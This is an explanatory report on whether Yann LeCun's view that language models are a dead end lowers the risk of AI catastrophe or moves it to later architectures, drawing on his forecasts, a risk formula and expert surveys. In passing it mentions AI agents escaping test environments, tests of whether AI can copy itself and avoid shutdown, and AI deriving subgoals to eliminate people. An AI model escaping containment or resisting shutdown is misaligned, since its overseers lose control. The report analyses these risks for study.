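# Do doubts about language models lower the risk of AI catastrophe, or move it to later systems?

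## What LeCun claims about language models, timing and danger

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who pioneered convolutional neural networks, which transformed image recognition. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He spent twelve years at Meta and was its chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, a report from a July conference, Dina (2026) wrote that LeCun considers the language models behind today's chatbots a dead end and left Meta to build a different kind of AI.

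LeCun is also one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might destroy humanity, a possibility that deeply worries Hinton and Bengio. His low opinion of language models seems to explain only part of his calm. A technology that cannot reach human intelligence can hardly take over the world, but he also expects machines to match people in every domain by other means, perhaps within ten years. The doubt about language models might therefore lower the risk of a catastrophe, or only move it to later systems that somebody else builds. The answer depends a good deal on what exactly he claims.

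### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

A world model is a learned component that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an agent's own actions. In a talk in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that a world model receives the state of the world and an action that the system imagines taking, then predicts the resulting state (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

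Human-level AI means AI that matches people in all the domains where people are competent. Many researchers call roughly the same thing "artificial general intelligence". LeCun dislikes that phrase because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said his group at Meta preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI. His company has kept the name.

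Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Catastrophe here means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

### Three separate claims

LeCun holds that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, that other architectures will, and that engineers can make those later systems safe by design. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one. Someone could accept his claim about language models and reject everything he says about safety.

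In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in AMI Labs, LeCun was asked whether language models will take us to human-level intelligence and answered, "Absolutely no." He doesn't call them useless. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) transcribes a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, in which LeCun complained that people had reduced his view to a soundbite. He said that language models are a dead end for anyone who wants human-level AI, and that they cannot understand the physical world, keep a lasting memory, reason or plan well enough.

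LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level intelligence, partly because a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as the biggest models get from text. He repeated the calculation in an interview that Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November 2026. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the publicly available text on the internet. At about three bytes a token, that is under 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 115 terabytes.

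The calculation compares raw volume, though, and one second of a child's view looks much like the next, so a terabyte of vision probably holds far less new information than a terabyte of prose. Children born blind also develop ordinary human intelligence, which suggests that counting bytes is a poor way to measure what a mind needs. And the conclusion applies only to text, while many current models also learn from pictures and video. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reported LeCun as saying that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video well, but still lack a reliable grasp of cause and effect in the physical world. The byte count does little to establish that they lack this grasp.

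His other reason is that a language model sends its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, so a one-word answer to a hard question gets no more computation than a one-word answer to an easy one. People think for longer about hard questions. They imagine scenarios in an abstract mental model and search among them for an answer, and LeCun thinks a machine with human-level intelligence must do the same.

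The limit applies to each token, however, so a model that writes out pages of working before it answers does use more computation on harder questions. The leading models now work this way. LeCun partly anticipated this reply when he told Thompson that people need to write their thinking down only in mathematics and perhaps in coding. These are also the two fields where he now makes exceptions. In Seoul he acknowledged that AI can prove theorems, but said that robots still cannot do household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without any training. He added that no one has a car that can drive itself anywhere without help, though a teenager learns to drive in hours. These examples are better evidence for his view than the arithmetic is, but a present gap does not by itself show that the gap is permanent.

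The term "language model" is also somewhat imprecise. LeCun told Thompson that "something will get there", but that by then we will no longer be able to call it an LLM. He expects language models to survive as the part of the later system that turns thoughts into words. Suppose a company adds memory, video training and a search procedure to a language model, and the result matches people at everything. LeCun could say that the architecture had changed, and the company could disagree. The name hardly matters to the risk, which depends on how much new work is needed to get from today's systems to dangerous ones, and "never" doesn't measure that work.

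LeCun is just as firm that other architectures will succeed. He told Thompson he had "no doubt" that machines would eventually match or surpass human intelligence in pretty much all domains. He favors the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He had worked for almost twenty years on the idea that a machine could learn how the world works by predicting what comes next in a video. Predicting every detail failed, he said, because most details are unpredictable. He gave the example of his own audience, which he could not see because he was speaking by video link. He could guess that most of the seats were taken, but not what each person looked like or the texture of the carpet. A JEPA system first learns to turn the video into an abstract summary that leaves out such details, and then predicts the next summary. A machine could use such predictions to compare the consequences of possible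 actions and choose a plan.

LeCun now has a commercial interest in this claim, but he made the case well before he left Meta. The slides of LeCun (2024), from a talk at Harvard in March of that year, list what he thinks is missing: world models, common sense, memory, reasoning and planning in stages, from broad steps down to small ones. He cites house cats, which can plan complex actions, and 17-year-olds, who can learn to drive in 20 hours. These examples prove that such efficient learning is possible, but not that JEPA is the way to achieve it. His certainty that such AI will eventually arrive requires only that some method work some day, while a forecast in years requires that one work soon.

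LeCun bases his claim about safety on the design of these later systems. He told Thompson that engineers will give each system an objective and a set of guardrails, which are limits that apply whatever the task, and that the system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective" within those limits. He calls this "safe by construction". A language model gets its objective from the prompt, and how it interprets the prompt depends entirely on its training. He also expects progress to be gradual, through systems at the level of a rat or a cat, which would leave time to learn how to make stronger ones safe. He granted that choosing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", but he thinks it is feasible.

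LeCun said the chance that some AI system will do something dangerous to at least some humans is about the same as the chance that your next jetliner will blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI is hardly regulated at all. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems go through testing and official approval, and that chatbots don't have to because they can do little harm. His reply answers the objection for the products of 2025, but leaves open who would test a human-level planner, and by what standard. LeCun was also comparing AI with a single flight. Airlines have made the odds of disaster on a flight tiny over decades, partly by studying crashes, but nobody could study a catastrophe in the sense used here and then try again.

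### His forecasts

Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported in April 2017 that LeCun thought researchers were still decades from building a human-level machine. By 2025 his most hopeful estimate had fallen to about ten years, and he gave a fuller version of this estimate that December on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). In October 2026 he spoke in Seoul against calls to slow AI development, as a Korean news site reported (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

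| Date | Source | What LeCun said | Calendar years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | LeCun, slides | "we are nowhere near human-level AI today" | None given |
| 8 July 2025 | Digital Watch | Human-level AI "possibly within the next decade"; "no less than five years" to be "on a good path"; "It could be 10, it could be more" | On a good path in mid-2030 at the earliest; human level possibly by mid-2035 |
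| 15 December 2025 | The Information Bottleneck | On his most optimistic view, something close to human "or maybe dog" intelligence in five to ten years; twenty years and more if an obstacle appears | End of 2030 to end of 2035; otherwise 2045 or later |
| 12 October 2026 | 박 | AI evolves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear | None given |
| 30 November 2026 (date of report) | Sina | Training on text alone will never give human-level AI | None given |

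The forecast of December 2025 appears to be his latest with a number in it.

A decade is LeCun's optimistic case. He told Thompson that the true figure was "probably more", because the work is almost always harder than researchers expect. His five years was also the shortest time he could imagine, and it was for being on a good path, not for reaching the goal. He treats it as settled that machines will get there and is uncertain only about when.

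"Or maybe dog" may be a smaller hedge than it seems, even though a dog is not a threat to civilisation. According to the podcast's description of the episode, LeCun thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the level of a dog, not the level of a human. If so, researchers who had built a machine as clever as a dog would have overcome most of the difficulty, and could reach human level fairly quickly. That seems to conflict with what he told Thompson about having time to practise on cats and rats. The two views are compatible if the last stage is easy but still slow, and he may well think so, but he would need to explain why an easy stage would take so long.

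### Extinction and the wish to dominate

LeCun gives no probability of extinction. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the article's text, his "zero concerns" are about a recent string of incidents in which AI agents got out of their test environments, not about extinction as the headline suggests. He blamed those incidents on poor human oversight and bad system design. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, also reports the two statements separately.

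In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박. He argued that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place, and that no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI improves gradually and in many fields.

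These reasons apply for very different lengths of time. It may be true in 2026 that current AI is not smart enough, but LeCun forecasts that this will change, possibly in the 2030s. Fine-tuning is a remedy for language models, which he expects other systems to replace. Only the appeals to safety standards and gradual progress could still apply to a machine that matches people at everything, and both are predictions about how engineers and companies will behave.

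LeCun made much the same distinction in July 2025. Thompson asked whether his optimism came from the belief that language models, under their current architecture, would never become all-powerful. "Yeah, it's a correct assessment," LeCun said, but he immediately explained that he was optimistic in the sense that he had no doubt human-level machines would come. When Thompson later asked why he was confident that this would not end badly, LeCun said that engineers would design the systems to be safe, and described the objectives and guardrails. He did not mention the limits of language models as a protection. He returned to their weakness only to explain why today's chatbots don't need to be regulated like aircraft. So he counts the limits of language models as one source of his optimism, but his confidence about human-level systems rests on how those systems will be designed.

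LeCun accepts that AI poses some dangers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he ranked the concentration of power through proprietary AI above all the others. He told Thompson that the biggest danger, "at least in the short term", was a future in which a handful of companies supply the assistants through which people see the whole digital world. That qualification leaves some room for other dangers later.

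LeCun has another argument, which would apply to a machine of any intelligence. Thompson put it to him as the view that an AI system is highly unlikely ever to have bad intentions. LeCun had given his reasons on Fridman's podcast the year before. He said that people who fear a takeover wrongly assume an intelligent system will want to take over. He argued that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, because they are social species. Orangutans are nearly as clever as humans, he said, but they are not social in that way and lack the desire. Machines will not be a species competing with ours, in his view, and will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in.

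This is a persuasive argument against the idea that a machine will become ambitious because it becomes intelligent. Intelligence and the desire for power don't always go together in nature or among people. But Hinton fears something else. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported in September 2026 that he thinks an AI system working towards whatever goal people give it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This could happen without any desire for power, if the system had an objective and could work out what would help achieve it. LeCun's proposed machines would have both, so the safety of his design depends mostly on its guardrails.

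## How a doubt about one architecture changes a probability of catastrophe

Many people have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how LeCun's doubt about language models should change each estimate, but the change depends on what the estimate measures.

### Three probabilities

Risk by a date is the probability that catastrophe happens before a stated year. Total risk is the probability that it ever happens. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe given that a particular kind of system has reached dangerous capability, meaning it is able to cause a catastrophe.

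People who publish estimates often don't say which of these they mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Hinton at 10 to 20% and Bengio at 20%, and warns that many experts give no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction or a permanent loss of power. Surveys at least ask everyone the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one from 2023, in which Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The question had no end date, so it was about total risk. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, from a 2023 survey. If the two means are comparable, researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century.

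*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a much older survey, has an example of conditional risk. Respondents assumed that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, then divided 100% among five outcomes. They gave 18% to the worst, an existential catastrophe. The two more theoretical groups gave it 18% and 24%, and the two more technical groups gave it 6% and 8%. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end has no reason to answer differently, because the answer is already conditional on human-level machine intelligence existing.

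### The formula

The risk by year T is a sum over each kind of system and each arrival date up to T. Each term is the chance that this kind is the first to reach dangerous capability, at that date, multiplied by the conditional risk for that kind, date and builder. In symbols:

R(T) = Σ p(k, t) × c(k, t, b), summed over every kind k and every date t up to T

Here p is the chance of arriving first, c is the conditional risk, and b is the builder. If several companies or countries might be the builder, c is an average that gives more weight to the likelier ones. Extending T without limit gives the total risk.

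The formula makes two simplifications. It dates a catastrophe to the year the system arrives, though the damage might come later. It also counts only the first arrival, so c has to include any catastrophe that follows from it. If the first dangerous system behaves well and then helps people build a second that doesn't, a catastrophe caused by the second is included in c.

LeCun's doubt lowers p for language models. It doesn't directly change c for anything.

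### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that there are only two routes to dangerous capability: language models and a new architecture. All the numbers in this example are inventions.

Someone without the doubt gives language models a 60% chance of having arrived first by 2035 and the new architecture 20%, which leaves a 20% chance that neither has arrived. If the conditional risk is 10% for both routes, the risk by 2035 is 10% of 80%, or 8%. Someone who shares the doubt gives language models 5% and the new architecture 55%, so the chance that either has arrived is 60% and the risk is 6%.

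The person without the doubt puts the chance of an arrival by 2060 at 95%, and the doubter puts it at 90% (5% for language models and 85% for the new architecture). Their risks of catastrophe by then are 9.5% and 9%. The doubt takes two percentage points off the risk by 2035, but only half a point off the risk by 2060.

The conditional risk of the new architecture could also differ from the 10% for language models. Someone who trusts LeCun's guardrails might set it at 2%. The doubter's risk by 2035 is then 0.5% from language models plus 1.1% from the new architecture. Someone who thinks planning agents are more dangerous than chatbots might set it at 20%, which raises the 1.1% to 11%.

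| Invented case | Risk by 2035 | Risk by 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| No doubt; 10% conditional risk for both routes | 8% | 9.5% |
| Doubt; 10% for both routes | 6% | 9% |
| Doubt; 10% for language models, 2% for the new architecture | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Doubt; 10% for language models, 20% for the new architecture | 11.5% | 17.5% |

If the conditional risks are equal, the doubt mostly moves risk from earlier years to later ones. If a dangerous system is also certain to arrive eventually, and the conditional risk is the same whenever it arrives, the total risk equals the conditional risk.

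If the new architecture's conditional risk is 20%, the doubt isn't reassuring even in the short run. A person without the doubt would put the risk of catastrophe by 2035 at 10%, with six points from language models and four from the new architecture, while the doubter would put it at 11.5%. The two estimates are equal when the conditional risk is a little under 16%. Above that, anyone LeCun persuades to doubt language models should become more worried about a catastrophe by 2035.

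The doubter's 55% is probably the least secure number here. Part of the rise from 20% follows from the word "first", since a new architecture is more likely to come first if its main rival fails. The rest assumes that companies would move their money and researchers to the new approach. A commenter on a 2026 post at Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, thought the big AI companies would find a system that keeps learning after training a much more attractive target if their current approach began to stall. But investors who had lost a fortune on language models might instead stop paying for AI research altogether. If the 55% were 25% instead, the doubter's risk by 2035 would be 3%, assuming equal conditional risks. The risk by 2060 would still be 9% if the new architecture still reached 85% by then.

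### The missing premise

Getting from "language models will not get there" to "catastrophe is unlikely" takes at least one more premise:

- No other route to dangerous capability arrives in the period that matters.
- The other route is safer.
- People put the delay to good use, so that even an equally dangerous kind of system is less likely to end in catastrophe when it comes.

The longer the period, the less plausible it is that no other architecture will arrive. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a forum post, argues that it is hard to train models on most of the intellectual tasks people do because computers can't grade them automatically. It also cites François Chollet, a former Google researcher, for examples of language models failing on unfamiliar problems. Such examples tend to become outdated quickly. Even if the post is right about 2032, that is weak evidence about 2045, or about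 2100, when a child born in 2026 will be 74.

Most specialists think artificial general intelligence is likely this century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a large panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. These forecasts cover every route, including language models, and the institute's definition leaves out physical work. LeCun would probably not consider such a system human-level AI, but his own optimistic forecast is in the 2030s, so he can hardly assume that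 nothing will arrive.

He relies mainly on the claim that the other route is safer. If he is right, c in the formula is lower for the new architecture at every date, which would cut the total risk as well as the risk by 2035. A useful delay would instead make c fall as t rises, which requires progress on alignment or government rules that work. Without either, a delay leaves c unchanged, and it could raise c if the eventual builders are less careful.

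### People who share the doubt

Someone can doubt that language models will become truly dangerous and still think AI catastrophe is likely. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of advanced AI at the Astera Institute, is one example. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, an interview from August 2025, Liron Shapira introduced him as someone who puts the probability of doom at 90% but thinks language models will plateau before they become truly dangerous. Byrnes expects the threat to come from a later kind of AI that learns and plans more like the brain does. He didn't expect it in 2025 or 2026, but thought it very likely in his lifetime.

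In another interview with Liron Shapira early in 2026, Byrnes took back the word "plateau". He said that chess programs haven't plateaued either, because they keep getting better at chess. He now thought that language models will keep improving but will always fall short of the human brain in some respects. He doubted that millions of them would build up new knowledge without limit, as people have, if they were sealed in a box for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore and no new training data. He admitted that the models had already become more capable than he would have guessed. His estimate of the probability of doom didn't change. He said that he would pick 90% if he had to pick a number, with all sorts of caveats, and that his difficulty in imagining a good outcome was partly a fact about himself.

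Byrnes and LeCun largely agree about the arrival half of the formula. Both expect language models to fall short and a different kind of system, one that plans, to succeed. They disagree about c. For Byrnes it must be around 90%, since he gives no end date and expects the new kind of AI to arrive eventually. He thinks such agents would be ruthless by default because of how they choose their actions. LeCun thinks engineers can build guardrails into them.

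LeCun says that language models won't reach human level, but the formula is about dangerous capability, which a system might have without matching people at everything. Byrnes told Shapira that language models might stop making progress and still be able to wipe out humanity. He thought it unlikely that they could wipe out humanity and then run the world by themselves, but when Shapira pressed him on what a takeover would require, he eventually said he didn't know. So even the 5% in the invented example needs a separate argument.

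Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has criticised language models for years. In June 2023 he told the news agency AFP that fears of extinction might be "overblown" for the time being, according to The Star's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023). By mid-2025 he had published a post titled *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, "p(doom)" being slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The title doesn't give his new figure, and his earlier one may have been very low. His case is weaker evidence than Byrnes's, but it suggests that a critic of language models can become more afraid of where AI is heading.

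### A study of the disagreement

The example of two prominent people shows only that the combination is possible. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), studied the reasons behind a wider range of estimates. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in the effective altruism movement had suggested them. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

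The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under machines they can't control would not count, though it is a catastrophe in the sense used in this report.

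The median sceptic's probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed existential threats for four months, and neither side changed the other's views much.

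The two groups hardly differed on whether powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would beat people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's median risk of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough risk, if such AI arrives, of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. This method is crude, but the results differ by a factor of about 170, so even a large error could still leave a wide gap.

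Some of that gap is still about timing, because the sceptics didn't think powerful AI in this sense would be dangerous straight away. Participants named the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". The sceptics thought important tasks would still need people, machines would be slow to gain physical skills, and society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. One of them, under the pseudonym James, said he would see the danger very differently if the question covered the next three centuries instead of this one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the long delay between powerful AI and human displacement among the questions still to be explained.

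Doubts like LeCun's turned up in both camps, but two participants who held them disagreed about how far away the alternative to scaling was. A sceptic called Gus didn't believe that scaling up existing models would be enough. Gus thought that progress would take new ideas, including some notion of causality, and concluded that superintelligence was not inevitable by 2100. A concerned participant called Ume also didn't believe that more computing power alone would be enough, but thought that researchers could get there by cleverly combining methods they already had.

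Two other sceptics expected limited gains from reading text, and said they would change their views on AI progress if machines could learn from sensory data as people do. LeCun is trying to build such machines. If he succeeds, the two sceptics will have one fewer reason to expect slow progress.

The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers would shift their forecasts and would mostly be known by 2030. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, which suggests that settling the argument about language models would not settle the argument about danger. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering this question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

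If a theoretical solution to alignment that most experts accepted appeared by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 2%. If METR found none of the dangerous abilities by then, it would fall only to about 23%. The sceptics wouldn't change their forecasts for a solution to alignment, but a collapse in AI investment would lower the median sceptic's figure from 0.1% to 0.05%. The concerned group's forecasts seem to depend most on conditional risk, while the sceptics' seem to depend more on the speed of progress.

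### The next thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues then gave the participants a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, the set included AI halving the human population and AI pushing average wellbeing below 4 out of 10. These are the median forecasts that at least one of them would happen:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
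| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly, because each is a separate median.)

The groups' estimates end up close together. The concerned participants put nearly all the danger in this century, while the sceptics spread it over the next thousand years. This looks like the invented example, where one person's risk comes earlier than the other's.

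But the study both broadened the set of outcomes and extended the period, and the broader set accounted for most of the narrowing between the two groups. On the original question, the concerned group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics'. With the broader set of outcomes, and still only to 2100, it was less than five times as high. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced it to 1.3 times. The sceptics gave 0.03% or less to each of three ways AI might cause extinction by 2100, and 4% to a large fall in wellbeing by then because people misuse AI. Much of their 30% may therefore be for serious trouble from AI that humanity survives.

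Nobody can check a forecast for 3023, and many of the participants said they had no confidence about events so distant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 shorter-term questions from the earlier tournament that now have answers. The participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated progress in AI. Language models did much better than they had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This is a reason to distrust a date like 2450, but not much of a reason to raise the sceptics' conditional risk, because someone who misjudges how soon a machine will arrive may still be right about what it will do.

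### Slow and rapid progress

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), comes closer to testing whether slower progress lowers the risk or postpones it. Its panel made their forecasts in May and June 2026. The survey defines a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The panel considered a slow future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

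The median expert puts the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The risk under rapid progress is about twelve times as high by 2030 and five times as high by both 2050 and 2100, while the gap grows from 4 percentage points in 2050 to 8 in 2100. If slow progress only postponed the danger, the two estimates should instead converge, as they did in the invented example, where the doubt had cut the risk by only about a twentieth by 2060.

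The experts may think that dangerous systems would still be rare in 2100 if progress were slow. Or they may expect such systems to arrive but be less dangerous because people had longer to prepare. Their written explanations favour the second possibility. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The panel therefore gives some support to the premise that people would use a delay well. But this support rests on the experts' expectations of how people would behave, and the panel's definition of catastrophe excludes a loss of control in which few people die.

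It is also unclear how well the slow future fits LeCun's view. An expert who imagines AI as only an assistant in 2030 probably imagines slow progress in 2035 too. In LeCun's most hopeful case, language models disappoint for a few years and then another architecture comes close to human level by 2035. That case would resemble the slow future in 2030 but could be much closer to the rapid one by 2035.

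## How much time the doubt implies

The delay is the gap between the year a dangerous system would arrive if language models could become one and the year it would arrive if they can't. LeCun's most optimistic forecast is that something close to human intelligence will appear between 2030 and 2035. Some people who expect language models to succeed think AI will outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. If both are right on their own assumptions, his doubt implies a delay of roughly three to eight years, though the two milestones aren't quite the same. His less optimistic estimate of twenty years or more implies a delay of at least eighteen years.

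Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that people now considered sceptics expect human-level AI within a decade or two, which was a radical forecast not long ago. LeCun is a good example of such a sceptic.

The delay may also be shorter than the difference between the two dates, because the two kinds of system may not develop separately. Companies may gradually turn language models into the later systems, and language models may help researchers find whatever replaces them.

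### What counts as a new architecture

LeCun criticizes language models for lacking five abilities: spending more computation on harder questions, searching among possible answers, remembering, planning, and understanding the physical world. The leading systems of 2026 have all five, some only in crude form.

Models didn't need a new architecture to vary how much computation they use. Companies used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train models to write out their working at length before answering. LeCun told Gamble that this is "a very, very inefficient way" of making a text predictor approach reasoning. He may be right, but his objection is to the cost, which companies have been willing to pay.

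He also said that language models have no real ability to search for an answer. This seems out of date as a description of current systems. Byrnes, who shares much of LeCun's doubt, told Liron Shapira that a model facing a new Olympiad problem might try twenty different things before it finds a solution. LeCun, though, means a search among imagined actions before the system takes any. A coding agent can often manage without that, because it can run the program, read the error message and try again. A failed program does almost no harm, but an agent that controls a chemical plant or a patient's blood sugar, two of the uses LeCun has in mind for world models, can't experiment so freely.

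The best evidence about planning comes from METR, which tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated the models' "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Work of that length takes some kind of plan. This result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, unless the models succeed almost entirely by trial and error. But he has a point about reliability, since few people would put a system that fails half the time in charge of a factory.

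Memory is a more serious gap. An agent can keep notes in a file and reread them, but its everyday work doesn't change its weights, the numbers in the network that store what it learned in training. Byrnes grants that a language model might invent a major mathematical concept, such as schemes, which are central to modern algebraic geometry. He doubts that it could then explore the concept for months and build on it, because all the new knowledge would have to fit into the text the model can take in at once. Shapira suggested a second program that watches the model, writes notes and starts another training run every few days. Byrnes didn't answer that directly, though he later said that language models can't keep adding good new knowledge to their weights in an open-ended way.

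Several companies are building models of the physical world. Gamble describes Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a world frame by frame as the user moves through it. The robotics company 1X trains a model on internet video and then on first-person footage, and a second model turns the first one's predictions into robot movements. LeCun would object that predicting every pixel is the wrong method. But in the conversation that Digital Watch transcribes, he said that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which "could be virtual", as long as it supplies far more information than text does, so a detailed simulation might qualify.

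Most people still use the term "language model" for a system that writes out pages of reasoning, keeps notes, uses tools and takes in video, although it is very different from the chatbots of 2022. The length of the delay depends on how much of today's systems a successor could reuse and on whether anybody knows how to build the rest.

### A successor that arrives in pieces

LeCun himself expects some reuse of language models. He would keep them as the part that turns thoughts into words, and he told Thompson that they or their descendants will become a repository of all human knowledge and culture.

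Suppose a company connects its language model to a better memory in 2027 and to a good world model in 2029. It uses the same data centres and engineers throughout, sells each version to pay for the next, and never abandons language models to start again. If the 2029 version is dangerous, someone who had predicted a dangerous language model by 2030 and someone who had said no language model would ever become dangerous could both claim to be right about it. LeCun would have been right about architecture, but the danger would have arrived with little or no delay.

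Reasoning training is a modest precedent for this. LeCun considers longer thinking essential, and companies added a version of it to their existing models without a pause in progress.

A real delay is more likely if the missing part can't simply be added to a language model, as LeCun thinks. A language model can score every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite, and he says this method can't learn how the physical world behaves. He described JEPA to Thompson as "completely different". Byrnes has a similar view of learning that continually changes the weights. If either is right, the missing part could take years of research that nobody can schedule, and the company with the best language model might have little advantage in finding it.

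Byrnes thinks that if anyone did get language models to learn in this open-ended way, the models would become less friendly and more ruthless. A hybrid could then arrive as early as a dangerous language model would have, but without the relatively good behaviour of today's models.

The wait for a wholly new approach also depends on how many people are looking for one, and several companies already are. LeCun's own company has reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round of funding, and Gamble lists Nvidia, Tesla, World Labs and others among the companies building world models of some kind. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in Paris in which LeCun said that every company in Silicon Valley is following the same recipe because none dares to fall behind. That would be a reason to expect a longer delay, but the investment in world models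 weakens it.

### Theorems and household robots

The mathematical results of 2026 are among the strongest evidence against LeCun's doubt. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a longstanding open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, which ran a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic, found the proof on the third day of a run.

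On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its language model, Claude. The paper constructs a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras describes the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

These results make it hard to maintain that language models can't reason at all. But LeCun had already made exceptions for mathematics and coding in 2025, before the results appeared. He told Gamble that in these two fields the manipulation of symbols "is actually kind of the substrate of reasoning". A proof is a string of symbols in which each step either follows or doesn't, so a system that handles symbols well can reason by writing. Deciding how to carry a sofa down a staircase isn't a matter of manipulating symbols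 in this way. If he is right, proving even a spectacular theorem is weak evidence that a model has common sense.

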